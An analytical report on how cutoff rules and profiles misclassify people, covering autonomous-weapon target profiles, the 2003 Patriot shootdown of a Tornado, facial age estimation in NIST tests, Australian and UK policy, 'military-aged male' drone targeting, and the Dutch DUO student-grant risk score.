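The height minimum would usually spare wheelchair users, because they measure less than 1.5 m when seated. Rules based on movement could have the opposite effect. Díaz Figueroa, Henao Orozco and colleagues (2022), in *The risks of autonomous weapons*, point out that wheelchairs, walkers and crutches change a person's speed, height and way of moving. People with psychosocial disabilities may shout or move unexpectedly, which a weapon could classify as a threat. Warnings can fail too, since a deaf person can't hear a spoken command and a blind person can't see a light signal.

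The article also quotes Gerard Quinn, a UN special rapporteur on disability rights, who questioned whether such weapons could determine if an assistive device makes its user a threat. By the same reasoning, a prosthetic leg might change a person's gait or heat outline enough to affect a match.

Almost all of this is inference. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has documented such bias in autonomous weapons, which armies had not yet used on a large scale. They argue from civilian software, such as commercial face-analysis programs that made errors on up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. These results are good evidence that error rates can differ widely between groups, but they cover only skin color and sex in software that classifies faces. They can't be used to estimate the error rate for wheelchair users near a weapon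 that tracks movement.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) describes a more relevant test, in which a researcher tried out an AI model of a kind that an autonomous weapon could use. The model would have used force against a person traveling backward in a wheelchair because it predicted that wheelchairs move forward. Adding more data made it more confident in the wrong prediction. The test did not involve an actual weapon, but it undermines the usual remedy for bias, collecting more data. If most of the new examples show wheelchairs moving forward, they reinforce the error.

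Human Rights Watch also warns that a system could mistake a shiny cane for a gun, which is plausible but still a prediction. There are fairly strong reasons to expect some gap wherever designers base limits on typical bodies and movements. We don't know how large the gap would be or which disabilities it would affect.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

In the best-documented failure of this kind, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. It happened late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British board of inquiry.

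The Patriot system identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic identification signal. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft did not reply to the signal, most likely because of a power failure that its crew did not know about. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The Patriot crew's display marked the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them, and they had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed.

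The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria make the system less likely to miss an unfamiliar missile, but more likely to classify a friendly aircraft as a missile.

The board also blamed factors other than the criteria. Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a limited picture of the surrounding airspace. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

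The summary lists five of the board's twelve recommendations. They call for research into failures of the Tornado's identification system, closer coordination over airspace, and various steps to share the findings and follow up on the American response. The commander who reviewed the inquiry added three more, including an identification check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure. None of these eight calls for narrower criteria in the Patriot computer, although the board had found the criteria too broad.

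The dead were friendly forces, not members of a protected group, so this was not a hidden exclusion. But the case is relevant to rules that spare people who show some sign of protected status. The missing reply counted toward the hostile classification, and the Tornado's crew could not correct a fault they didn't know about. A civilian whom a sensor fails to recognize as one would be in the same position. The case also shows that requiring a human to decide whether to fire is a weak safeguard when that person has a minute to decide and sees little more than the system's classification.

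### Whether sensors should select people at all

The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly. It argues that whether someone is a lawful target depends on status, conduct and intent, which a general profile can't capture. For example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain remains protected, but may lose that protection if the theft is meant to help the enemy. Sensor data from a surrendering soldier may closely resemble data from one preparing to shoot. A person can also become protected within seconds, so whoever activates the weapon can't assess in advance whether the unknown person who later triggers it will be a lawful target.

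Defenders of such weapons compare them with human soldiers, who shoot civilians out of fear, exhaustion or revenge. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine with no need to protect itself could hold its fire until the target was clearer. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke the rules of war programmed into it. The British government made a more modest claim at UN talks in 2019, in a statement quoted by Article 36, that new technology could improve soldiers' awareness and offer more precise, less powerful weapons for use in cities. Human Rights Watch, which opposes weapons that target people, accepts that soldiers and police officers also violate rights, "sometimes egregiously".

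In a second paper, *Targeting people* (2019), Article 36 too quickly dismisses the ethical governor as an imaginary technical fix. Whether some future system would kill fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do is an empirical question, and answering it would require error rates for both in the same situations.

But Arkin's argument does not justify cutoffs on physical measurements, because a machine's calm is an advantage only if it can interpret what people are doing. A sensor that measured standing height to the millimeter would remove the errors from posture and noise, but every percentage in the table above would stay the same. The remaining errors occur because height does not determine whether someone is a lawful target. Adding features helps less than one might hope. Article 36 argues that even detecting a firearm, together with data on clothing, gestures, height and location, would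 not be enough to make the person holding it a valid target.

Some opponents would reject even a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Article 36 and Human Rights Watch argue that using sensor data to select people to kill treats them as objects, and that this wrongs soldiers as well as civilians. The ICRC also has serious ethical concerns, but it argues from the law of war as well, and evidence about what sensors can recognize matters to that legal argument.

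If states decide to allow these weapons anyway, Article 36 proposes a ban on profiles that select people even partly by characteristics associated with age, race or gender. This would probably rule out the height minimum too, since a height minimum selects people partly for being as tall as adults. Another option is to keep civilians out of the area with fences and military monitoring, as the rules for some minefields require. This protects civilians as long as the fences and monitoring are maintained, but it doesn't protect a soldier inside the fence who is wounded or trying to surrender.

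## Cutoffs on age and estimated age

Height is a poor guide to age, so a height minimum can't reliably spare children. Many civil systems apply a cutoff to age itself, which they either take from a record or estimate from a photo of the face. The two kinds of cutoff fail in different ways.

A bartender who reads a driver's license applies a cutoff to recorded age. If the record is right, the bartender makes no mistakes about who is 18. People can still dispute whether age is a good proxy for what the rule is about, such as maturity in alcohol laws or the risk of cheating in the Dutch rule for student grants. Mistakes about age itself affect people whose documents are missing or wrong. For example, officials often record 1 January as the birthday of refugees who don't know theirs, so a boy born in December can become an adult on paper almost a year early.

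Facial age estimation doesn't require documents. The software is trained on photos of people of known age and estimates a person's age from a new photo. Every estimate has some error, and near the legal limit even a small error can change the decision.

### The challenge age

Suppose the software is right on average and its errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 3 years. With a cutoff of 18, it would let through about 37 percent of people who had just turned 17. Shops and websites therefore often set a cutoff above the legal limit, called the challenge age. With a challenge age of 25, anyone estimated to be 25 or older gets in, and everyone else has to prove in another way that they are at least 18.

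The price is that the software stops more adults. How many depends on the spread of its errors and on whether it tends to guess too low or too high. These are the results for people aged exactly 30 and exactly 17 at a challenge age of 25:

| Errors in the estimate | 30-year-olds stopped | 17-year-olds let through |
|---|---|---|
| Right on average, standard deviation 3 years | 5% | 0.4% |
| Right on average, standard deviation 4 years | 11% | 2.3% |
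| 2 years too low on average, standard deviation 3 years | 16% | 0.04% |
| 2 years too high on average, standard deviation 3 years | 1% | 2.3% |

If the first row describes one ethnic group and the third row another, adults in the third-row group are stopped more than three times as often as those in the first, although the spread of errors is the same. Fewer teenagers in the third-row group get through, so an audit that counted only minors would rate the software as better for that group.

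More accurate age estimation would mean fewer 30-year-olds are stopped, but it would not help 19-year-olds. Even a perfect estimator would stop every adult under 25, because the cutoff is set at an estimated age of 25.

### What NIST measured

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public test of this software. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, describe the method and, in updates through August 2025, the results for 33 algorithms. The photos come from four sources, whose sizes Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, lists:

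- 6.2 million visa photos from US consulates in Mexico
- 2.7 million webcam photos of travelers entering the United States, often badly lit or at an angle
- 1.5 million mugshots from US police
- 1.1 million application photos from US immigration offices, which are of good quality and show people from many countries

NIST (2026) counts a minor estimated to be at or above the cutoff age as a false positive, and an adult estimated to be below it as a false negative.

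The trade-off is visible in the results for an algorithm from the German company Cognitec, tested on application photos against a legal age limit of 18. The figures for minors cover ages 13 to 17 and give less weight to the younger ages. The figures for adults weight every age from 18 to 71 equally, so readers can calculate what a perfect estimator would have scored.

| Challenge age | Minors let through | Adults stopped | Adults a perfect estimator would stop |
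|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 3.0% | 7.7% | 7.4% |
| 25 | 0.6% | 13.9% | 13.0% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 20.2% | 18.5% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 26.4% | 24.1% |

The choice of challenge age causes nearly all of the inconvenience. Raising it from 28 to 31 stops another 6 percent of adults and has no visible benefit for minors, at least on photos this good.

These averages conceal large differences between groups. Here are the shares of 17-year-olds whom two algorithms took to be 25 or older:

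| Born in | Cognitec, girls | Cognitec, boys | Yoti, girls | Yoti, boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 8% | 0.6% | 11% | 1.2% |
| East Asia | 1.5% | 1.0% | 12% | 2.0% |
| Eastern Europe | 0.6% | 0% | 5% | 0.6% |

The margins of error are wide (the 8 percent could be anywhere from 5 to 11), but Yoti's gap between girls and boys is too large to be due to chance. Most algorithms let through more girls than boys, though a few do the reverse. NIST's test uses region of birth as a proxy for ethnicity.

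NIST adds results as developers submit new algorithms. Many of these results are mean absolute errors, the average distance in years between the estimated and true age. If errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero, a standard deviation of 3 years corresponds to a mean absolute error of about 2.4 years. In the 13 February 2026 update, an algorithm from the company ROC had a mean absolute error of 2.5 years for South Asian women, 2.9 for West African women and 2.5 for West African men. According to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*, these were the lowest errors of any algorithm for those groups.

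Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that Dermalog's new algorithm had the lowest false positive rate in the May update, 1.7 percent at a challenge age of 25. Innovatrics brought its mean absolute error for East African men and women below 3.5 years. Entrust's Onfido algorithm wrongly stopped 6.0 percent of women and 12.8 percent of men. This may be because it guesses women to be older than men of the same age, in which case it would also let through more girls.

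Mean absolute error is a poor guide to who gets stopped, because it treats guesses that are too high and too low alike. It also depends on which group the developer chooses to report. Yoti's chief executive, quoted in Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*, cites an error of 1.71 years for white men aged 18 to 30 in mugshots. The operator of a website with customers of both sexes and many ethnicities shouldn't expect an error that low.

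### Adults missing from the data

NIST reports results by age, sex and region of birth, but not by disability. The software may consistently misjudge the age of adults with Down syndrome, facial paralysis, severe burns or a growth disorder. There are so few of these adults that the overall false negative rate would hardly rise even if the software stopped all of them.

The regional results have gaps too. The six regions are East and West Africa, Eastern Europe, and East, South and Southeast Asia. They leave out the Middle East, the Pacific and Latin America, although the visa photos from Mexico provide some Latin American data. NIST's list of East African countries includes Ethiopia and Sudan but not Eritrea.

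If the software gets someone's age wrong once, it will probably do so again. Hanaoka and colleagues ran six algorithms on photos that the artist Noah Kalina took of himself almost daily over many years. All six overestimated his age, typically by about five years, and the error often persisted throughout. By the same logic, an adult whose age the software underestimates by five years would fail a challenge at 25 until about the age of 30, however many times they retook the photo. An average error rate of 5 percent can mean that everyone fails one check in twenty, or that one person in twenty fails every check, which is much worse for the people affected.

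### Australia's limit of 16

Australia was the first country to bar children under 16 from having social media accounts. Since 10 December 2025, its law has required large platforms to take reasonable steps to keep them off, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. The law does not prescribe a method, but it does not let platforms make government ID the only way to prove age, which makes estimating age from a person's face attractive.

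A challenge age works less well here because many 16-year-olds have no license or credit card to show if their estimated age falls below the cutoff, while most 30-year-olds have at least one. A cutoff of 19 would keep out nearly all 15-year-olds, but it would also stop most of the 16- and 17-year-olds who are legally allowed in.

Without a margin, errors near the limit are frequent. ABC News reported in June 2025 that, in early results from the trial commissioned by the Australian government, face estimates fell within 18 months of the true age in 85 percent of cases. If the errors were normally distributed and averaged zero, their standard deviation would be about one year. A cutoff at 16 would then admit about a third of children aged fifteen and a half and reject about a third of those aged sixteen and a half. Real errors probably don't fit this distribution so well, since ABC News also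 reported that some tools had placed 15-year-olds in their twenties and thirties.

In January 2026, Australia's online safety regulator announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts they identified as belonging to under-16s. This count doesn't measure how many of those accounts belonged to older users or how many under-16s kept theirs.

### Asylum seekers in the United Kingdom

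The British government plans to use age-estimation software on young asylum seekers who arrive without documents and say they are children. The same kind of software can cause a 16-year-old to lose an Instagram account, which is a fairly mild harm by comparison.

At present, border officials must treat such a person as a child unless two officers independently decide that appearance and demeanor "very strongly suggest" an age significantly over 18. No social worker is involved at this stage, and there is no right of appeal, so the decision can be challenged only through judicial review (Jha, 2026, *Classified Before Heard*). A child classed as an adult is sent to adult accommodation and may face detention. The child also loses the right to have a responsible adult at the asylum interview and is less likely to get the benefit of the doubt.

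Officers already mistake some children for adults. Inspectors looked at 100 initial decisions from 2023–24. Local authorities later ruled on 29 of the people officers had treated as adults, and found that 22 were children. Doubtful cases are more likely to reach a local authority, so this is not the error rate for all officers' decisions. But Biometric Update's *UK selects Cognitec for facial age estimation in asylum assessments* cites official figures of 326 people initially assessed as adults and later found to be children, which Jha dates to the second half of 2025 alone.

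Mistaking an adult for a child matters too. The Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026) points out that adults sometimes claim to be children to avoid removal, and that placing an adult among children can put the children at risk. Lottie Winson reports in *Local Government Lawyer* that officials assessed more than 6,400 people in the year to March 2026 and found 43 percent to be adults.

Software could in principle make decisions about age more consistent, but POST, the UK Parliament's research office, reports that its accuracy is lowest around ages 16 to 18. Most unaccompanied children who claim asylum in Britain are 16 or 17, according to a critical report summarized by the immigration-law site EIN.

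Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analyzed a leaked Home Office evaluation and found that one system classified more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds as adults when the photos were of the lower quality typical at a border. Assuming the cutoff was 18, the system overestimated the ages of the children it misclassified by at least a year. Random error alone can't explain such a high rate, because a system that guessed too low as often as too high would put fewer than half of 16-year-olds at 18 or older.

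The evaluation covered seven tools. AI Directory, summarizing reporting by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, gives an average error of 4.6 years for women and girls from sub-Saharan Africa. An overestimate of that size would classify a girl of thirteen and a half as an adult, but the average can't be used to determine how often this happens. Human Rights Watch's *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) also stresses the worse results for Africans and calls on the government to scrap the plan.

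Performance at the border could be even worse. According to *The UK Will Scan Asylum-Seekers’ Faces for Age Checks*, most of the test photos were high-quality images of people with documents. The few photos from first encounters were "routinely worse" than later ones of the same people, and the evaluators couldn't separate the effect of the photo from the effect of the person's physical condition on arrival.

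A higher cutoff would prevent many of these errors. On NIST's good photos, Cognitec's algorithm put only 1.6 percent of 16-year-olds at 25 or older. If officers ignored any estimate below 25, the software would rarely count against a child, and the rule would fit the current standard of "significantly over 18" fairly well. But the software would then not help with adults in their early twenties, who are presumably the hardest for officers to judge.

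The Home Office has chosen Cognitec as its supplier, but the software is not yet in use. A minister had told the UK Parliament that it could be part of the system during 2026. As of November 2026, the plan was to finish testing in 2026 and start using the software at the border in 2027. The campaign group Foxglove says the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, refuses to publish the official assessments of the software's impact.

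The Home Office describes the software as a supplementary tool that won't make definitive decisions. This offers some protection, but an officer who has only a young person's appearance to go on may find it hard to disregard the software's estimate. Jha objects mainly to the timing, because the estimate would come before a social worker or, usually, a lawyer is involved, and the first decision determines which procedure the young person enters.

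### "Military-aged male"

In war, people watching video have long estimated ages by eye. One result is the category "military-aged male", which combines sex with apparent age. No treaty defines it, and its lower age limit can change during an operation.

David Cloud of the *Los Angeles Times* reconstructed one such case from the transcript of an American drone crew's conversations. In February 2010 the crew followed three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. Analysts watching the video reported 21 military-aged males and two possible children. When someone asked how old the children were, the answer was adolescents or teens, and the people on the radio agreed that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles, which were carrying civilians. The Americans counted 15 or 16 men killed, and a woman and three children among the wounded.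 Village elders counted 23 dead, including two boys aged three and four.

The category can also affect how officials count the dead. In May 2012 Jo Becker and Scott Shane, citing several administration officials, reported in the *New York Times* that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants, unless explicit intelligence cleared them after their deaths. Counterterrorism officials defended this as simple logic, arguing that people near known terrorist activity or with a senior al-Qaeda member were probably involved.

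The White House denied this a year later, in a fact sheet of May 2013. It said that males of military age could be non-combatants and that the government did not deem all such males near a target to be combatants. The Director of National Intelligence repeated the denial in July 2016 and estimated that 473 strikes outside active war zones from 2009 through 2015 had killed 64 to 116 non-combatants. Estimates by non-governmental organizations ranged from about 200 to about 900. The denial rules out an automatic rule, but age and sex could still have counted heavily in individual cases, and outsiders can't tell whether they did without the evidence for each death.

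Counting all men as combatants can greatly understate civilian deaths. If a strike kills two fighters, five civilian men, and three women and children, this method reports three civilian deaths instead of eight. The five false positives are recorded as correct decisions, so an auditor who relied on those records would never find them.

Like a height minimum in a target profile, the category "military-aged male" reverses the legal presumption of civilian status. A man counts as a fighter because of his age and sex until something clears him. Suppose a village of 1,000 people has 250 men of military age, and 10 of them are the village's only fighters. Knowing that someone is a military-aged male raises the chance that he is a fighter from 1 percent to 4 percent, so 96 percent of the people in the category are civilians. The officials' argument about location is stronger, since the share of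 fighters may be much higher in a commander's compound. But it still relies on the company a man keeps, and a commander's drivers, cooks and sons may be civilians.

Article 36 raises the same problem with "signature strikes", in which drone operators attack groups of unidentified men who match a pattern associated with terrorism. It also points out that the law of war prohibits adverse distinctions based on sex and similar criteria, and that civilian men get less protection than other civilians if their age and sex count against them. A man can't easily change either trait the way he can take off a uniform.

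People made the decisions in all of these strikes. As with height, a weapon that measured age and sex without error could still select mostly civilians.

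## A points table for fraud checks: the Dutch student grant case

The Netherlands pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. Some students claim it by registering at another address while they still live at home. From 2012 to 2023 DUO, the agency that pays the grant, used a points table to help decide whose homes to visit. The table combined a student's type of education, age and distance from the parents' address into one score. It did not use machine learning or include students' origin, but students with a family background outside Europe were far more likely than others to get a visit.

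### Why DUO wanted a risk profile

In 2007 fraud investigators in Twente, in the eastern Netherlands, told the education minister that they regularly came across students who did not live where they said they did, but that they had no power to act on it. DUO's predecessor only compared the student's registered address with the parents' address, so it missed students who falsely registered with an aunt or a neighbor. Members of parliament asked questions in 2009, and a law that took effect in 2012 gave DUO more means to act.

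*Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study DUO commissioned from the non-profit Algorithm Audit, reconstructs how the profile was developed. Officials and investigators searched lists of students by hand for suspicious patterns, relying on experience and what they called common sense. In one pattern, two or more families registered their children at each other's addresses. Distance from the parents is a reasonable criterion if these families live near each other. DUO set the weights in 2010 using data on 934 students, but it did not document how it chose them, and the surviving spreadsheet is missing formulas.

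DUO also had a practical reason to rank students, since it could pay for only a few thousand home visits a year and most random visits find nothing. In a random sample from 2014, 3.6 percent of students misused the grant, while 38.9 percent of DUO's targeted checks that year found misuse. DUO estimated that misuse fell by 30 million euros between 2011 and 2014. Dutch courts allowed risk profiling in benefit checks under certain conditions, and DUO's criteria were public from 2012.

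The agency reviewed the profile after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. It looked for direct discrimination and found none, but it apparently did not consider indirect discrimination.

### How the table worked

The formula was

score = R1 × (R2 + R3).

R1 was the education factor: 1.2 for levels 1 and 2 of vocational education (the lowest), 1.1 for levels 3 and 4, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. R2 depended on age and on the distance between the student's postcode and the parents':

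| Distance from parents | Age 15–18 | 19–20 | 21–22 | 23–24 | 25–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same postcode, different address | 120 | 110 | 105 | 100 | 80 |
| Up to 1 km | 100 | 95 | 85 | 75 | 65 |
| 1–2 km | 95 | 85 | 75 | 65 | 60 |
| 2–5 km | 85 | 75 | 65 | 55 | 45 |
| 5–10 km | 75 | 65 | 55 | 45 | 35 |
| 10–20 km | 50 | 40 | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| 20–50 km | 35 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| 50–500 km | 20 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
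| Unknown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R3 added up to 30 points for some older students, mainly those who had left home young and stayed at the same address for years. It is zero in the examples below.

DUO sorted students into risk categories by score: 0 meant unknown risk, 1 to 19 very low, 20 to 39 low, 40 to 59 medium, 60 to 79 high, and 80 or more very high. The audits group the top two categories as "high risk", so the cutoff at 60 matters most.

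A student aged 21 or 22 who lives between 5 and 10 km from their parents has an R2 of 55. The score is then 44 at university, which is medium risk, and 66 at the lowest vocational levels, which is high risk. If a student at those vocational levels moves from just under 10 km away to just over, R2 drops to 30 and the score to 36, which is low risk.

The education factor in effect gave each type of education its own distance cutoff. At this age, a university student was classed as high risk only if they lived within 2 km of their parents. The limit was 5 km for students in higher professional education and 10 km for vocational students.

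### From a score to a home visit

A high score did not automatically lead to a visit. DUO divided the list by region. A staff member then went through each regional list, in principle from the highest score down, and picked as many students as the outside investigators could visit. In 2014, staff picked about 2,400 of the 42,800 students with high-risk scores.

Staff had instructions to skip some students, such as couples, single parents and residents of student houses. They also had instructions to look for certain living situations among students with medium or higher scores, including an address near the student's parents, a home shared with unrelated elderly people and a home with too many residents for its floor area.

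Distance therefore counted twice, once in the score and again in the hand selection. In 2014, students who shared a postcode with their parents had scores 3.7 times the average, but their chance of a visit was 8.3 times the average. Algorithm Audit thinks the instructions are the likely cause of this gap.

Staff could also see each student's name. Algorithm Audit found no evidence that individual staff were prejudiced, but this is weak reassurance because its research did not cover how the hand selection came to favor some groups over others.

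### The gap at each stage

In 2023 Dutch journalists reported that lawyers had represented 376 students accused of misuse, 367 of whom had a migration background. Students who hire a lawyer are not a random sample, and DUO kept no records of origin to check the figure against. In May 2024 Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied totals by origin. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used them to follow all 248,650 students who had the grant on 1 February 2014.

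A student counts as having a non-European migration background if the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe. Grandchildren of migrants count as being of Dutch origin.

| Stage in 2014 | Share with a non-European background | Rate compared with students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 22.0% | – |
| Scored as high risk | 36.0% | 2.0 times |
| Picked by hand for a home visit | 63.2% | 6.2 times |
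| Had a visit that found nothing wrong | 45.5% | 3.0 times |

About 28 percent of students with a non-European background had high-risk scores, against about 14 percent of students of Dutch origin. About 3 percent of the first group and about 0.5 percent of the second got a visit. These figures cover everyone with the grant, so they have no sampling error.

If DUO had drawn its visits at random from the students with high-risk scores, students with a non-European background would have been about twice as likely to be selected as students of Dutch origin. Hand selection roughly tripled that ratio, to 6.2. Even among students with high-risk scores, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be on the list for a visit as those of Dutch origin (about 12 percent against 2 percent). An auditor who tested only the points table would have missed most of the gap.

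### Why education and distance widened the gap

Two of the three features gave more points to groups in which a non-European background was more common. In 2014, students with a non-European background made up 63.3 percent of grant recipients at the lowest vocational levels and 13.2 percent at university. They made up 42.1 percent of recipients who lived up to 1 km from their parents but in a different postcode, and 11.1 percent of those who lived more than 50 km away.

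The points for age narrowed the gap but did not close it, because the table gave older students fewer points and students over 24 more often had a non-European background.

Of the two features that widened the gap, distance had much more influence on an individual score. The education factor multiplied a student's points by 0.8 to 1.2, so it could raise a score by at most half. A 19-year-old living in the same postcode as their parents got more than five times the points of one living 50 km away. But at the lowest vocational levels, distance was only weakly related to origin: 57.5 percent of students living close to their parents had a non-European background, compared with 53.5 percent of those living far away. For these students, most of the correlation with origin came from the type of education.

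Students can have innocent reasons to live near their parents, such as a crowded family home or a cheap room at a relative's house. A student who really has moved out for one of these reasons gets the same points as one who has not.

Van Huffelen and Dijkgraaf (2024), then members of the Dutch government, confirmed to parliament that DUO had given vocational students the highest risk factor and university students the lowest. Unlike ethnicity, type of education is not itself a protected characteristic. Algorithm Audit points out that such a distinction can be lawful and still be unwanted by society.

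### Missing addresses and exempt homes

In 2014, 34,050 students were in the "unknown" category because the distance to their parents was missing. Sometimes DUO did not know who the parents were, as with some refugees, and sometimes it had no address for them. An unknown distance scored zero points, so these students ranked below even the lowest-risk students. Staff picked about 0.4 percent of the "unknown" group for a check, compared with 5.6 percent of high-risk students.

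Zero points suggested that the risk was low, but DUO had no information about it. The random samples are too small to show how high it was. They showed misuse by 1 of 69 students in the unknown category in 2014 and by 3 of 44 in 2017.

Missing values can also hide a gap. For 2019, Algorithm Audit reports that students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to have a high-risk score. The bias in the table seems to have disappeared because, by then, about 41 percent of students with a non-European background were in the unknown category. If we leave that category out, 48 percent of students with this background had high-risk scores, compared with 34 percent of everyone else, a ratio of 1.4. The same correction raises the 2014 ratio from 2.0 to 2.3.

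The 2019 average combined two groups that the table treated in opposite ways. Students born outside Europe often had no parental address on file and so scored zero. Students born in the Netherlands to parents from outside Europe usually had one, often nearby, and were overrepresented in the high-risk categories in both years.

In a program that gives extra help to people with high scores, counting a missing address as zero would shut out refugees without anyone deciding to exclude them. An auditor should therefore count the missing values in each group and calculate selection rates with and without the affected records.

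DUO also left student houses out of its checks. In 2013 it checked 366 students living in student houses in Groningen, found little misuse and ran into practical and legal difficulties, so it sensibly stopped checking such houses. Because the number of visits depended on how many the investigators could carry out, exempting these students made visits to others more likely. If students of Dutch origin are more likely to live in student houses, which seems plausible, the exemption widened the gap. Algorithm Audit mentions the exemption as a possible cause but has no figures on who lived in student houses.

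### What selective checking does to fraud figures

In 2014, DUO's home visits found 1,240 cases of misuse, and 86.3 percent of them involved students with a non-European background, who made up 22 percent of recipients. This figure alone does not show that these students committed nearly all the fraud.

Much of the difference arises because DUO finds misuse only among the students it investigates. Students with a non-European background received about 63 percent of the visits. If visits had found misuse equally often in every group, these students would have made up about 63 percent of the detected cases, even if they misused the grant no more often than anyone else. Students of Dutch origin who misused the grant were much less likely to get a visit, so most of their misuse never entered the figures.

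Based on the audit's totals, however, about 60 percent of visits to students with a non-European background found misuse, compared with about 16 percent of visits to everyone else. A defender of DUO could therefore argue that these students got too few visits rather than too many.

The 60 percent describes only the students whom staff picked, not the whole group, so that conclusion doesn't follow. Staff may have had stronger grounds for suspecting these students, for example because a student was registered with relatives around the corner from the parents. Investigators may also have judged similar evidence more harshly in some homes than in others, which Algorithm Audit could not examine. Or misuse may have been more common in the group. The figures from the visits can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

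A random sample could show whether misuse rates differ between groups, because it checks students regardless of their score or living situation. But the 2014 sample had only 387 students, 14 of whom misused the grant. If it reflected the population, about 85 of the students had a non-European background, and at the average rate about 3 of them would have misused the grant. With 3 cases in 85, the group's true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 percent. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between rates of 3 and 6 percent, DUO would have needed a sample of roughly 2,500. It made more than 3,000 checks that year, which would have been enough if it had chosen the students at random.

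Selective checking can also distort the rule. If DUO picked the 934 students used to set the original weights because they looked suspicious, any group overrepresented among them could have received too much weight from the start. This is impossible to check because the documentation is missing. DUO considered changing the profile in 2015 and reviewed it again later, but left it as it was. The results of biased visits therefore apparently did not feed back into the weights year after year, whereas they would in a system that retrains on its own results.

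### Whether the score predicted misuse

The random samples can also be used to test the score. DUO drew one in 2014 from all recipients and one in 2017 from vocational students only.

| Risk category | Misuse found, 2014 | Misuse found, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high (60 and above) | 7 of 49 (14%) | 2 of 111 (2%) |
| Medium (40–59) | 5 of 38 (13%) | 2 of 29 (7%) |
| Low or very low (1–39) | 1 of 231 (0.4%) | 4 of 109 (4%) |
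| Unknown (0) | 1 of 69 (1%) | 3 of 44 (7%) |

In 2014 the score helped predict misuse, which was far more common above a score of 40 than below it. But misuse was about as common among medium-risk students as among high-risk ones, so the sample does not support a cutoff at 60 in particular. Algorithm Audit concludes that the data could support two risk categories but not six.

In 2017, high-risk students in the sample no longer misused the grant more often than others, though the numbers were too small to rule out a modest effect. The individual features predicted misuse no better. None of the 52 sampled students who lived within 2 km of their parents had misused the grant, while 4 of the 38 who lived 10 to 20 km away had.

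Students who started higher education from 2015 onwards no longer received the grant, so DUO was increasingly checking vocational students. In the 2014 sample, the link between distance and misuse was not statistically significant among vocational students alone. For most of the time DUO used the table, then, there was no good evidence that it worked for the population being ranked.

A random visit to a high-risk student in 2014 would have found misuse about 14 percent of the time, going by the small sample, while DUO's actual checks found it 39 percent of the time. Hand selection probably accounts for much of the difference, so the high success rate doesn't show that the table worked well. If it does account for much of the difference, the step that most widened the gap between groups was also the most effective at finding misuse, and simply abolishing it would have meant finding less. DUO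 never tested whether other instructions could have found as much misuse with a smaller gap.

### Apology, court ruling and refunds

DUO stopped selecting students by risk profile in 2023. On 1 March 2024, education minister Robbert Dijkgraaf and DUO's director-general apologized for indirect discrimination. In a debate later that month (Tweede Kamer, *Fraudebestrijding door DUO*, 2024), the member of parliament Beckerman asked why the apology did not cover students whom DUO had wrongly accused of fraud. Dijkgraaf answered that the warnings and the investigation that followed had been about whether the process was fair.

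The Dutch data protection authority investigated separately and also concluded that the selection was discriminatory and unlawful. Holstege and colleagues cite an interview in which the authority's chair said such rules were "around every corner" in Dutch executive agencies. They also found much the same pattern in DUO's scores using a clustering method that needs no data on origin.

On 29 October 2024 the Overijssel District Court ruled on one student's appeal. According to a letter from the minister to the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament, the court held that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully because indirect discrimination had led to the student's selection. DUO could not use that evidence and had no other evidence for its decision. The ruling covered only this case, but the minister expected other decisions to fail in court for the same reason.

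In November 2024 the government therefore decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that resulted from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023, and set aside 61 million euros. More than 10,000 students qualify, according to LINDA.'s *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug*, so the average is roughly 6,000 euros per student.

The refunds do not match the harm very well. Students who really were living with their parents also get their money back, because DUO can no longer rely on the evidence against them. The rule's false positives, students whose visits found nothing wrong, get no refund because they paid no fine. There were about 1,570 of them in 2014 alone.

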